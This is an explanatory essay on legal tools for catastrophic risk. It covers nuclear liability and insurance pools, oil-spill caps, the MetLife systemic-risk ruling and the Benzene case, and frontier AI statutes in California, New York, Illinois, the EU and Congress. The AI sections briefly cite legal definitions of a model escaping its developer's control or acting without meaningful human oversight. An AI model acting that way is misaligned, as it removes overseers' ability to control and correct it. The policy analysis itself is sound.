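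On the merits, Burger treated the ceiling as an ordinary economic regulation, which judges uphold unless it is irrational. He wrote that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but that an accident costing more than $560 million was extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred. In return for the ceiling, victims got a guaranteed fund and did not have to prove fault.

The trial judge had also found that the ceiling encouraged carelessness. Burger answered that owners still had to satisfy the licensing authorities, and that a utility might suffer the largest losses in an accident and even go bankrupt. The threat of bankruptcy is a weaker deterrent than he suggested, because the firm in the example would refuse the cooling system even though an accident would wipe out its entire $1 billion. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the regulator has also required $1.06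 billion of property insurance at each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. This insurance provides money for the clean-up, but it also moves part of the owner's loss to an insurer.

Burger's answer therefore depends mainly on licensing, which is changing. *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) describes a proposal to reduce reporting of non-emergency events, let plants staff control rooms more flexibly and alter earthquake requirements. The regulator says it can do this without compromising safety, and some of the old rules may have achieved little. But Congress extended the ceiling to 2065 before it could know how strict licensing would be.

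### What the ceiling is worth to the industry

Critics call the ceiling a subsidy because without it owners would need more insurance. Some defenders reply that nobody has received anything, since no accident has ever exceeded the ceiling. The economist Anthony Heyes rejects this reply in the magazine Regulation (2002), writing that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

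Estimates of the subsidy range from about $600,000 to $60 million per reactor per year. The highest, for the years before 1982, comes from Dubin and Rothwell's *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990). They took the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover, added an official estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, and fitted a curve to the losses in between. In a comment on that article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten, which would reduce it to between $6 million and $15 million. The Congressional Budget Office reached the lowest estimate in *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008), using engineering studies of accidents instead. It warned that this was not a precise estimate, but calculated that even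 a subsidy ten times larger would add only 1 per cent to the cost of power from a new plant.

Part of the gap is real, because the ceiling had risen from $560 million to about $10 billion by the time the budget office wrote. The rest comes mostly from ignorance about very large accidents. Heyes admits that his corrected figure is no more trustworthy than the one he corrected, because both depend on someone at an insurance company knowing the true odds and pricing them correctly, and he doubts that anyone does. In 2025 insurers charged about $1.1 million a year to cover a site with one reactor for $500 million. They could set that price without deciding whether a $100 billion accident was ten or a thousand times less likely than a $1 billion one.

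The ceiling's effect on care depends on the owner's wealth. Suppose the firm in the example owns one reactor. Under the Act, a $100 billion accident would cost it $166 million in payments to the pool, besides the reactor itself. If Congress abolished both the pool and the ceiling, the firm would lose its whole $1 billion, but its average loss would still be only $100,000 a year, and it would still refuse the cooling system. For a firm worth $50 billion, the average loss would rise from about $17,000 to $5 million a year, and the firm would buy the system, which would save it $2.5 million. The ceiling therefore weakens incentives most for companies rich enough to pay for more of the harm, unless they would put their reactors into subsidiaries with few assets if the ceiling were removed.

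Nobody has measured this effect. In a Canadian lawsuit over a similar liability ceiling, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the ceiling must make accidents more likely, but that he could not say by how much. The effect would disappear if regulators left plant owners no choice about safety, but Winter pointed to evidence that the utility Ontario Hydro had choices and considered their cost. If the government wants to support nuclear power, Heyes would prefer an open cash grant, since it would not reduce what a careless owner has to pay.

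### What the pool adds

Defenders of the Act value the fund more than the limit on liability. When Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area around Three Mile Island, insurers already had money available for their living expenses. The insurers later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. But the last lawsuit did not end until 2003, and the total cost was about $71 million, roughly half of what private insurance alone would have covered.

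No accident has yet required the pool to pay, but Fukushima suggests it could be far too small. The Congressional Research Service cites reports of more than $90 billion in damages to the public there. It calculates that the liability ceiling for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because three reactors would each trigger a round of payments. Earth Track, a group critical of energy subsidies, says Japan's liabilities are more than 15 times the American pool for a single accident.

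The pool also gives each reactor owner less reason to be careful and a reason to watch the others. Once damage passes $500 million, the owner of the failed reactor pays about one cent of each further dollar, if it owns no other reactors, and the rest of the industry pays the other 99 cents.

There is some evidence that insurers push nuclear plants to operate more safely. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how private insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations with the owners. A separate insurer, which the utilities own jointly, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

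This is a good argument for compulsory insurance and shared liability, but a weaker one for the ceiling. Insurers can inspect a plant whether or not its owner's liability is capped. The ceiling limits how much one owner can owe for another's mistake, which probably makes the pool easier for the industry to accept. Removing the ceiling without adding other protection would leave American victims, like Fukushima's, with an unlimited claim against a company that couldn't pay it.

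### The oil-spill cap and a tax on the rest

In 2010, the law on offshore drilling capped a company's liability but did not make other drillers share the cost of an accident. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company responsible for a spill had to pay for removing the oil, but owed no more than $75 million for other damage unless it had been grossly negligent or otherwise reckless. When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in April 2010, it released 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, nearly twenty times as much as the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled in 1989. BP set up a $20 billion fund, 267 times the cap. A small company could not have done so. Other drillers did not have to contribute and had no financial reason to inspect BP's well beforehand.

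Viscusi and Zeckhauser want to replace such caps with a two-tier system. In the first tier, the firm in charge would be strictly liable for all the damage and would have to show in advance that it has enough assets and insurance to cover most disasters. For deepwater drilling, they suggest starting from the $20 billion in BP's fund. In the second tier, the firm would pay a yearly tax into a fund for victims, equal to the average damage it might cause beyond that amount.

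The table applies their system to the firm from the start of this section. The firm has $1 billion of its own and buys $19 billion of insurance, and the tax covers the remaining $80 billion.

| Source of payment | Share of a $100 billion loss | Average cost per year | Yearly saving from the cooling system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's assets | $1 billion | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Insurance | $19 billion | $1.9 million | $950,000 |
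| Fund financed by the tax | $80 billion | $8 million | $4 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $10 million | $5 million |

The firm now gains $5 million by spending $2 million, so it installs the system. This works only if the insurer and the tax authority can see the improvement and lower their charges accordingly.

The government would also need to know the right tax. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest asking other oil companies or insurers to bid for a small part of the excess risk, say 5 per cent. In the example, the bidder could lose up to $4 billion, and a fair bid would be $400,000 a year. Twenty times the lowest bid gives the correct tax of $8 million. But a bidder with only $1 billion could not pay the full $4 billion either, so it might bid $100,000, which would reduce the tax to $2 million. Bidders would therefore have to prove that they could pay. Even then, the lowest bid may come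 from whoever most underestimates the danger.

The tax need not be exact. At half the correct rate, the cooling system would still save the firm $3 million a year and be worth buying. At a hundredth of the correct rate, it would save about $1 million and the firm would not buy it. Estimates for nuclear power differ by a factor of about a hundred, so the proposal suits oil drilling, which has a longer record of spills, better than reactors. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also distrust regulators, whom they consider underpaid, poorly informed and open to political pressure, yet their plan relies on regulators to set the tax and the financial requirements. They would also keep safety rules, which the example suggests would be necessary if the tax might be badly wrong.

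They call the financial requirements for both the oil and nuclear industries "ridiculously low". That was fair for oil, but their $375 million figure for nuclear power leaves out the pool, which held many times as much.

### Trout's lessons for AI

Trout thinks the nuclear system could be adapted to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a ceiling, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout would require insurance mainly because developers could not pay for a catastrophe themselves and because the most successful of them may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium would make them pay for the risk every year, whatever they believed about it.

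Trout also expects insurers to study how an AI catastrophe could happen, since they would have no past ones to rely on. They would probably pool their money to offer enough cover, as nuclear insurers do. The pool would then have no competitors to profit from its safety research or take its customers.

Trout would set the proposed ceiling well above what a developer could pay, so that it reduces deterrence only slightly. Trout suggests that raising it much beyond $200 billion, about 12 times the Price-Anderson ceiling, would make developers do less work without making them more careful. A pool of developers would also have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. If five developers had to raise $200 billion after an accident, each would owe $40 billion, compared with $166 million per reactor under Price-Anderson.

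Mutual monitoring may not carry over to AI either. Many American utilities have had their own service areas, so they lose little by telling one another about a faulty valve. AI developers compete for the same customers and have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. A reactor stays in one place under one operator, whereas thousands of businesses may use an AI model in ways its developer never sees. Making only the developer liable gives those businesses less reason to be careful. Trout replies that users can do less to prevent harm as AI systems become more autonomous. That is plausible when a system fails by itself, but not when somebody deliberately misuses it.

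Trout does not claim that insurance can replace regulation, and the nuclear record supports that caution. The institute's warnings carried weight partly because it could take them to a regulator with power over the plant. Trout limits the proposal to catastrophes that somebody could insure and leaves larger ones to the government. The government's share might be very large. Private insurers have almost 70 years of experience with reactors, yet they cover each site for $500 million, a quarter of 1 per cent of $200 billion.

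## MetLife v. FSOC: what a regulator must prove about systemic risk

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities. When those securities fell in value, AIG could not find the cash it owed. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, offered it a loan of up to $85 billion because officials feared that its failure would bring down other firms. Systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread in this way through a connected system.

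A firm that starts a financial crisis pays for little of the damage, because its shareholders can lose only what they invested. The remaining losses fall largely on people who never dealt with the firm. Regulators had rules to keep banks safe, but AIG wasn't a bank, and none of its regulators had dealt with the threat it posed. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can "designate" a non-bank financial company by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's, which places the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The company must then follow stricter rules on capital, ready cash and risk management, and plan for its own orderly failure.

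The council may designate a company if "material financial distress" there could endanger American financial stability, or if the company's size, connections or activities could do so. The Act lists ten factors to consider, such as how much the company has borrowed, how soon it must repay and who already regulates it. The council may also consider any other "risk-related factors" it thinks appropriate. The list does not include the probability of distress or the cost of supervision.

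### Three faults in one decision

The council designated four non-banks in 2013 and 2014, the last being MetLife, the largest American life insurer. The council's staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from them. In December 2014 the council voted nine to one to designate the company. Roy Woodall, who held the seat the Act reserves for an insurance expert, voted against.

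The council reasoned that financial trouble at MetLife could spread in two ways. Firms and investors that MetLife owed money might not be repaid. MetLife might also have to sell its investments quickly, which would lower the value of similar investments held by others.

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation. The Act let her ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". This test favours agencies, but an agency fails it by ignoring a relevant factor or by abandoning its own policy without saying so.

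The council had departed from its own guidance on assessing the probability of distress without acknowledging the change. The guidance, published in 2012, said the council would use three of its six categories of analysis to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the council assumed distress and used all six categories to assess its effects. An agency may change its policy if it gives reasons, but the council's lawyers insisted that its position had never changed. Collyer did not hold that the Act itself requires an estimate of probability.

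Collyer found that the council had also departed from its promise to find a threat only where the damage to the financial system would be severe enough to harm the wider economy. The council added up what MetLife owed and said repeatedly that creditors "could" suffer losses, but it didn't estimate any. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, the assets that creditors could seize if MetLife didn't pay, arguing that creditors would sell those assets and drive down prices. Forced sales did spread losses in 2008, but the council hadn't estimated their effect either. Collyer said that if collateral shifts the danger from creditors' losses to forced sales, the council should not have counted that danger in full under both.

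The council could have roughly estimated the losses from a MetLife failure. Investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife debt. If they recovered 70 per cent of it after a failure, they would lose about $9.2 billion. The council could then have checked whether any large bank's share of that loss would endanger the bank.

The third fault was that the council had refused on principle to consider cost. Collyer relied on Michigan v. EPA (2015), a case about mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate the plants if this was "appropriate and necessary", and the agency had decided that cost was irrelevant to that question. It estimated that the regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits it could measure from cutting the toxic pollutants were $4 million to $6 million, although the same equipment would also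 remove soot, a benefit worth tens of billions. The Supreme Court held that the agency had to consider cost, because no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. The Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis.

Collyer applied this reasoning to the council's power to consider other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. The council has the better argument on the wording of the Act, because permission to consider whatever it thinks fit is different from an instruction to act only when action is appropriate. But MetLife had also argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more likely to fail, which is plainly a matter of risk, and the council never answered that argument in court.

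### Supposing the worst

The government appealed, then settled with MetLife in 2018 under a new administration, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. By October of that year the Financial Stability Oversight Council had released the other three companies too. The council gave its fullest reply to Collyer five years later, in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023). The Act refers to companies that may threaten stability "in the event of" their distress. The council takes this to mean that it must assume a company is failing and ask what would follow.

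It also argued that nobody can predict which companies will fail. On 10 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers reported that it was worth $28 billion more than it owed. Two days later, experts from the biggest banks could not agree on whether it was solvent, and on the next business day it declared bankruptcy. The rating company Moody's put Lehman's chance of default above 5 per cent only about two months before the bankruptcy, and kept its estimate for AIG below 5 per cent until the day of AIG's rescue.

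A low figure for AIG was not necessarily wrong, since some firms with a 4 per cent chance of default do default. Testing the estimates would require checking whether about four in every hundred such firms default. Even if the estimates were accurate, two months' warning would be of little use to the council, which needs much longer to designate a company. The Federal Reserve may then have to write the rules.

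The council added that officially finding a company likely to fail could start a run, in which creditors rush to get their money out. Regulators keep banks' safety ratings secret for this reason. None of the four designations caused a run, but none included an estimate of the probability of failure, so they don't show what would happen if a designation included one.

Critics objected that the council would treat a very safe company and a fragile one alike. The council answered that no financial company is immune to distress, and that the Federal Reserve can adjust its rules to each company's riskiness. It rejected MetLife's argument about cost because the expense of supervision would not make a company's distress more dangerous if distress occurred. That reasoning works only because the council assumes distress. If it had to consider how likely distress was, it would also have to consider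 any cost that made failure more likely.

One critic cited an estimate that designation would have cost AIG $100 million to $150 million a year. The council replied that a financial crisis would cost vastly more. That reply compares an annual cost with a loss that may never happen, so it omits P, the probability of the loss, from the Hand formula. If a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and supervision would prevent a quarter of the expected loss at a cost of $125 million a year, the benefit would exceed the cost only if the annual probability of failure without supervision were above 1 in 1,000.

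| Chance of failure per year | Expected loss per year | Loss that supervision prevents | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | Gain of $1.125 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $125 million | Break even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $12.5 million | Loss of $112.5 million |

The council is right that nobody can say which row describes a given company. It could still publish the break-even figure, here 1 in 1,000, and ask whether anyone could be confident that the company was safer than that. Few people would be confident about a firm that borrows overnight to buy risky securities. A life insurer whose customers mostly can't demand their money at once would have a much better case. The calculation would also show how much the result depends on the guess that supervision prevents a quarter of the loss.

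### Guidance that changes with the government

The council's members change with the administration, and its guidance has changed with them.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | Proposed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the likelihood of distress? | Yes, according to Collyer; no, according to the council | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must the benefits justify the costs? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |
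| Try other regulators first? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In 2019 the council went further than Collyer had required by also promising to let existing regulators deal with a risky activity before it considered designating any single company. Two former chairs of the council and two former chairs of the Federal Reserve estimated that a designation under those rules would take six years or more. That is longer than a presidential term, so a new administration could abandon an unfinished designation.

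The latest proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), would bring back most of the 2019 approach. To estimate the likelihood of distress, the council might use market measures much like those that gave no warning about AIG. It would assume a weak economy and stress across the whole financial industry, which should make a fragile company easier to recognise. The council concedes that failures are unpredictable and says it would not try to show that distress was "reasonably likely". It has not decided what probability would be enough and has asked the public for suggestions.

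The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the council would for the first time consider "impediments to economic growth", including burdensome financial regulation, when looking for threats to stability. A rule that slowed growth could then count as a cost weighing against a designation and also as a threat to stability.

The council voted unanimously to publish the proposal (Investment Company Institute, *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework*, 2026). In July it discussed the public's comments and was still working on a final version (U.S. Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026). On 29 September it voted on its budget and minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026), and the 2023 guidance remained in place. The council is unlikely to designate any company under guidance it wants to replace.

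Collyer's ruling does little to prevent these reversals, because an agency may change course if it explains why. The institute, which represents investment funds, wants the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act. That bill would require the council to consider alternatives before designating a company, whichever party is in power.

### Benzene and the demand for numbers

Judges had pushed American agencies to quantify risks long before MetLife sued. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace air limit for benzene, a chemical in petrol that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe and that industry could afford the change. The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice John Paul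 Stevens wrote for four of the five justices in the majority that OSHA must find a "significant risk" at the existing limit before lowering it.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well call the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. Those odds differ by a factor of a million, and he left the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. He also said that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions.

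The water example has the same problem with units as the methyl bromide case, because it gives the risk of a single drink. If 230 million Americans each drank five glasses a day, they would drink more than a billion glasses, and about one person would die every day from the "insignificant" risk. Over 75 years, each person's chance of dying from it would be about 1 in 7,300.

OSHA gathered more figures and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, after workers had waited seven years. It estimated that 45 years of work at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, which supported its case for the stricter limit. That was nearly a hundred times the risk that Stevens had thought a reasonable person might call significant. Justice Thurgood Marshall had warned in dissent that Congress wanted protection from chemicals whose effects scientists were only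 beginning to discover.

In *False Certainty*, the law professor Diana Winters (2013) blames the Benzene case for making numerical risk assessment the dominant method in American health and safety regulation. An agency using this method identifies a hazard, estimates how the danger varies with the dose, measures people's exposure, and combines the results into a single figure. Winters argues that this figure looks objective but conceals policy choices.

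Suppose that 10 per cent of workers die after long exposure to 100 parts per million of a chemical, and nobody has data on lower doses. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, it is 1 in 1,000 at 1 part per million. If it falls with the square of the dose, it is 1 in 100,000. If there is a safe level above 1 part per million, the risk is zero. An agency can therefore pass or fail Stevens's test depending on how it assumes risk varies with dose, and a judge who sees only the final number won't know that the result depends on that assumption.

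Her more serious criticism is that a demand for numbers can defeat a precautionary statute, one that tells an agency to act before it has proof. An agency that must quantify a danger has to wait for evidence, which may mean waiting until people have been harmed. Winters cites an account of how the Environmental Protection Agency spent much of the 1980s arguing internally about which benzene emissions posed a "significant risk", until a court ordered it to issue standards. The administration at the time was also hostile to regulation, so the Benzene case may not have caused all of the delay. Her argument is stronger for finance, because major financial crises are few and differ greatly from one another, whereas scientists could count leukaemia cases among workers.

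The opposing argument is that an agency that doesn't have to give numbers can regulate almost any large company, because on some set of assumptions its failure "could" threaten the financial system. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported MetLife in court, complained in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that the council had substituted "conclusory statements for reasoning". The council had also carried out the first two stages of its review without telling MetLife. A company in that position doesn't know which part of its business to change to avoid designation.

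Winters partly agrees. She calls numbers an "invaluable tool" and wants judges to look harder at an agency's figures when its own members disagree, as Woodall did in his dissent, or when its reading of the statute is strained.

Courts should require the council to estimate the losses from a company's failure, but not the probability of that failure. The council can estimate from the company's accounts who would lose money, and roughly how much, so Judge Collyer was right to object when it didn't try. It cannot reliably estimate the probability of failure years ahead, and a judge who insisted on that would make the power to designate companies almost unusable. The council could instead calculate the break-even probability, at which the benefits of designation would equal its costs. This would give the company something definite to dispute without requiring a forecast.

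Judges should also remember that a designated company can go straight to court, whereas someone who might lose a job in the next crisis would struggle to show standing to sue the council for not designating a dangerous company. Winters criticises courts for demanding numbers in standing cases too. If judges hear complaints only about too much regulation, each new demand for proof makes it harder for the council to regulate without making it harder to do nothing.

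### An old statute and a new danger

The council asked Collyer to defer to its reading of the Act, but Loper Bright ended Chevron deference in 2024. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially a consistent one. The council has reversed its stated policy on probability twice since 2012 and is proposing a third reversal, so judges will give little weight to its current view on that question.

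Loper Bright leaves agencies more latitude where Congress has expressly given them discretion. The Supreme Court mentioned words such as "appropriate" as a sign of that discretion, and told judges to check that the agency stays within its authority and reasons properly. The council's authority to consider the risk-related factors it "deems appropriate" looks like such discretion, which helps its argument that it may leave out cost.

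The major questions doctrine is a greater obstacle to action against new dangers. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for decisions of vast economic and political significance. It rejected the EPA's plan to move electricity generation away from coal, which relied on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act. Supporters say that elected legislators should make such decisions. But legislators usually write broad language because they can't foresee every danger, and under this doctrine broad language may not be enough to let an agency act on a new one.

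OSHA had run into the same problem earlier that year. It had ordered large employers to have their workers either vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested every week. The order covered some 84 million people, and OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Supreme Court blocked it because a 1970 law about workplace dangers did not clearly extend to a disease that people also catch at home, at school and at sports events. OSHA had produced the kind of figures that the Benzene case requires, but they did not help because the majority objected to the agency's authority.

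The power to designate companies is probably safe from this doctrine, since Congress granted it explicitly. But it covers only companies with at least 85 per cent of their revenue or assets in finance. If most American banks kept their records with one cloud computing company, its failure could stop payments across the country, yet the council could not designate it as a non-bank financial company, however strong the evidence. Congress would have to extend the power to such a company before it failed, whereas it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the power, almost two years after the rescue of AIG.

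## Frontier AI statutes: writing catastrophic risk into law

Unlike the Dodd-Frank Act, the first laws on frontier AI came before a disaster. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had to define catastrophes that no AI system has yet caused, then decide what developers must do about them. The American states mostly require developers to publish their precautions and follow them. The European Union also lets its regulator take a model off the market.

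### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have let a new Frontier Model Division reset the computing threshold starting in 2027.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing with little supervision what would be a crime if a person did it. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would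 cause or materially enable a critical harm. This is close to the negligence standard, but it would have applied before anyone was hurt. The state's Attorney General could seek an injunction, or a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but thought a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, because a small specialised model might be just as harmful. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. California enacted a second bill along those lines, SB 53, in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic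 risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A model that helped a thousand poisoners kill one person each would therefore fall outside the definition, and the legislators left such diffuse harm to other laws.

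Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model. One with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, but the public can't obtain these summaries. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who assess such risks for reporting a catastrophic danger. Only the Attorney General can sue over breaches of the publication and reporting duties, for up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't give officials the power to stop a model because it is dangerous.

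The most original part of the law is the duty to follow the framework, which makes a company's own promises enforceable. But a company can limit this duty by promising little. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and another promises to "consider all relevant evidence". If each released a model with a 1 in 100 yearly chance, only the first could be fined. It could avoid the fine by weakening its framework before the release, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

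### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature began with a stricter bill too. The version it passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower test than California's. Legislators later repealed that text and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, at 72 hours, and its maximum penalty is higher, at $3 million for repeated violations.

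Illinois followed in July 2026. Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have acted but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

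In both states, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. Neither law lets the state reject a statement because the model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. Under the version the Illinois Senate passed, a company that failed to file would owe $1,000 a day (Illinois General Assembly).

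*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the controversy over SB 1047 partly explains the shift from liability to transparency. That shift made the bills easier to pass but removed the only provisions that would have let anyone intervene before a release.

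### The European Union's different route

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" differently from financial regulators, as a large-scale risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Such a risk can spread through the many products built on these models, and may threaten health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition contains no figure for deaths or damage. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

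Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duty to reduce risk applies whatever a company has promised, which is the main difference from SB 53. A voluntary code published in July 2025 gives more detail. Companies that sign it decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and should not go ahead with a model that exceeds it.

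The European Commission enforces these duties and can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion of revenue, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission may discover a danger only after the model is in use.

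| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million from some causes | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | No figure |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, or designated |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and don't release at unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it | Same, plus a yearly audit in Illinois | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
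| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Court injunction | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### What Congress has considered

Dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Congress had passed none of the proposals described here by early December.

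In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give a legal basis and funding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal centre that tests AI models (American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, much as the three states require. Breaches could lead to civil penalties. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, referral to the Attorney General would be mandatory if a catastrophic risk were imminent. The developers' main duties and a ban on certain state laws would both last three years. One safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

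The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, puts the audits and transparency reports from that draft into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require developers to report more incidents than the states do. In California, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report unauthorised access to the weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes this but complains that the government would learn a great deal and still be able to act only on large events.

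In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. It would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), summarising Reuters' account of the talks). The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. They were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)).

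In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had drafted and pitched to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damages. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

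Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test developers and their models. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and that no other agency could suspend its development, release or internal use. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its policies sensible.

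### One model under three texts

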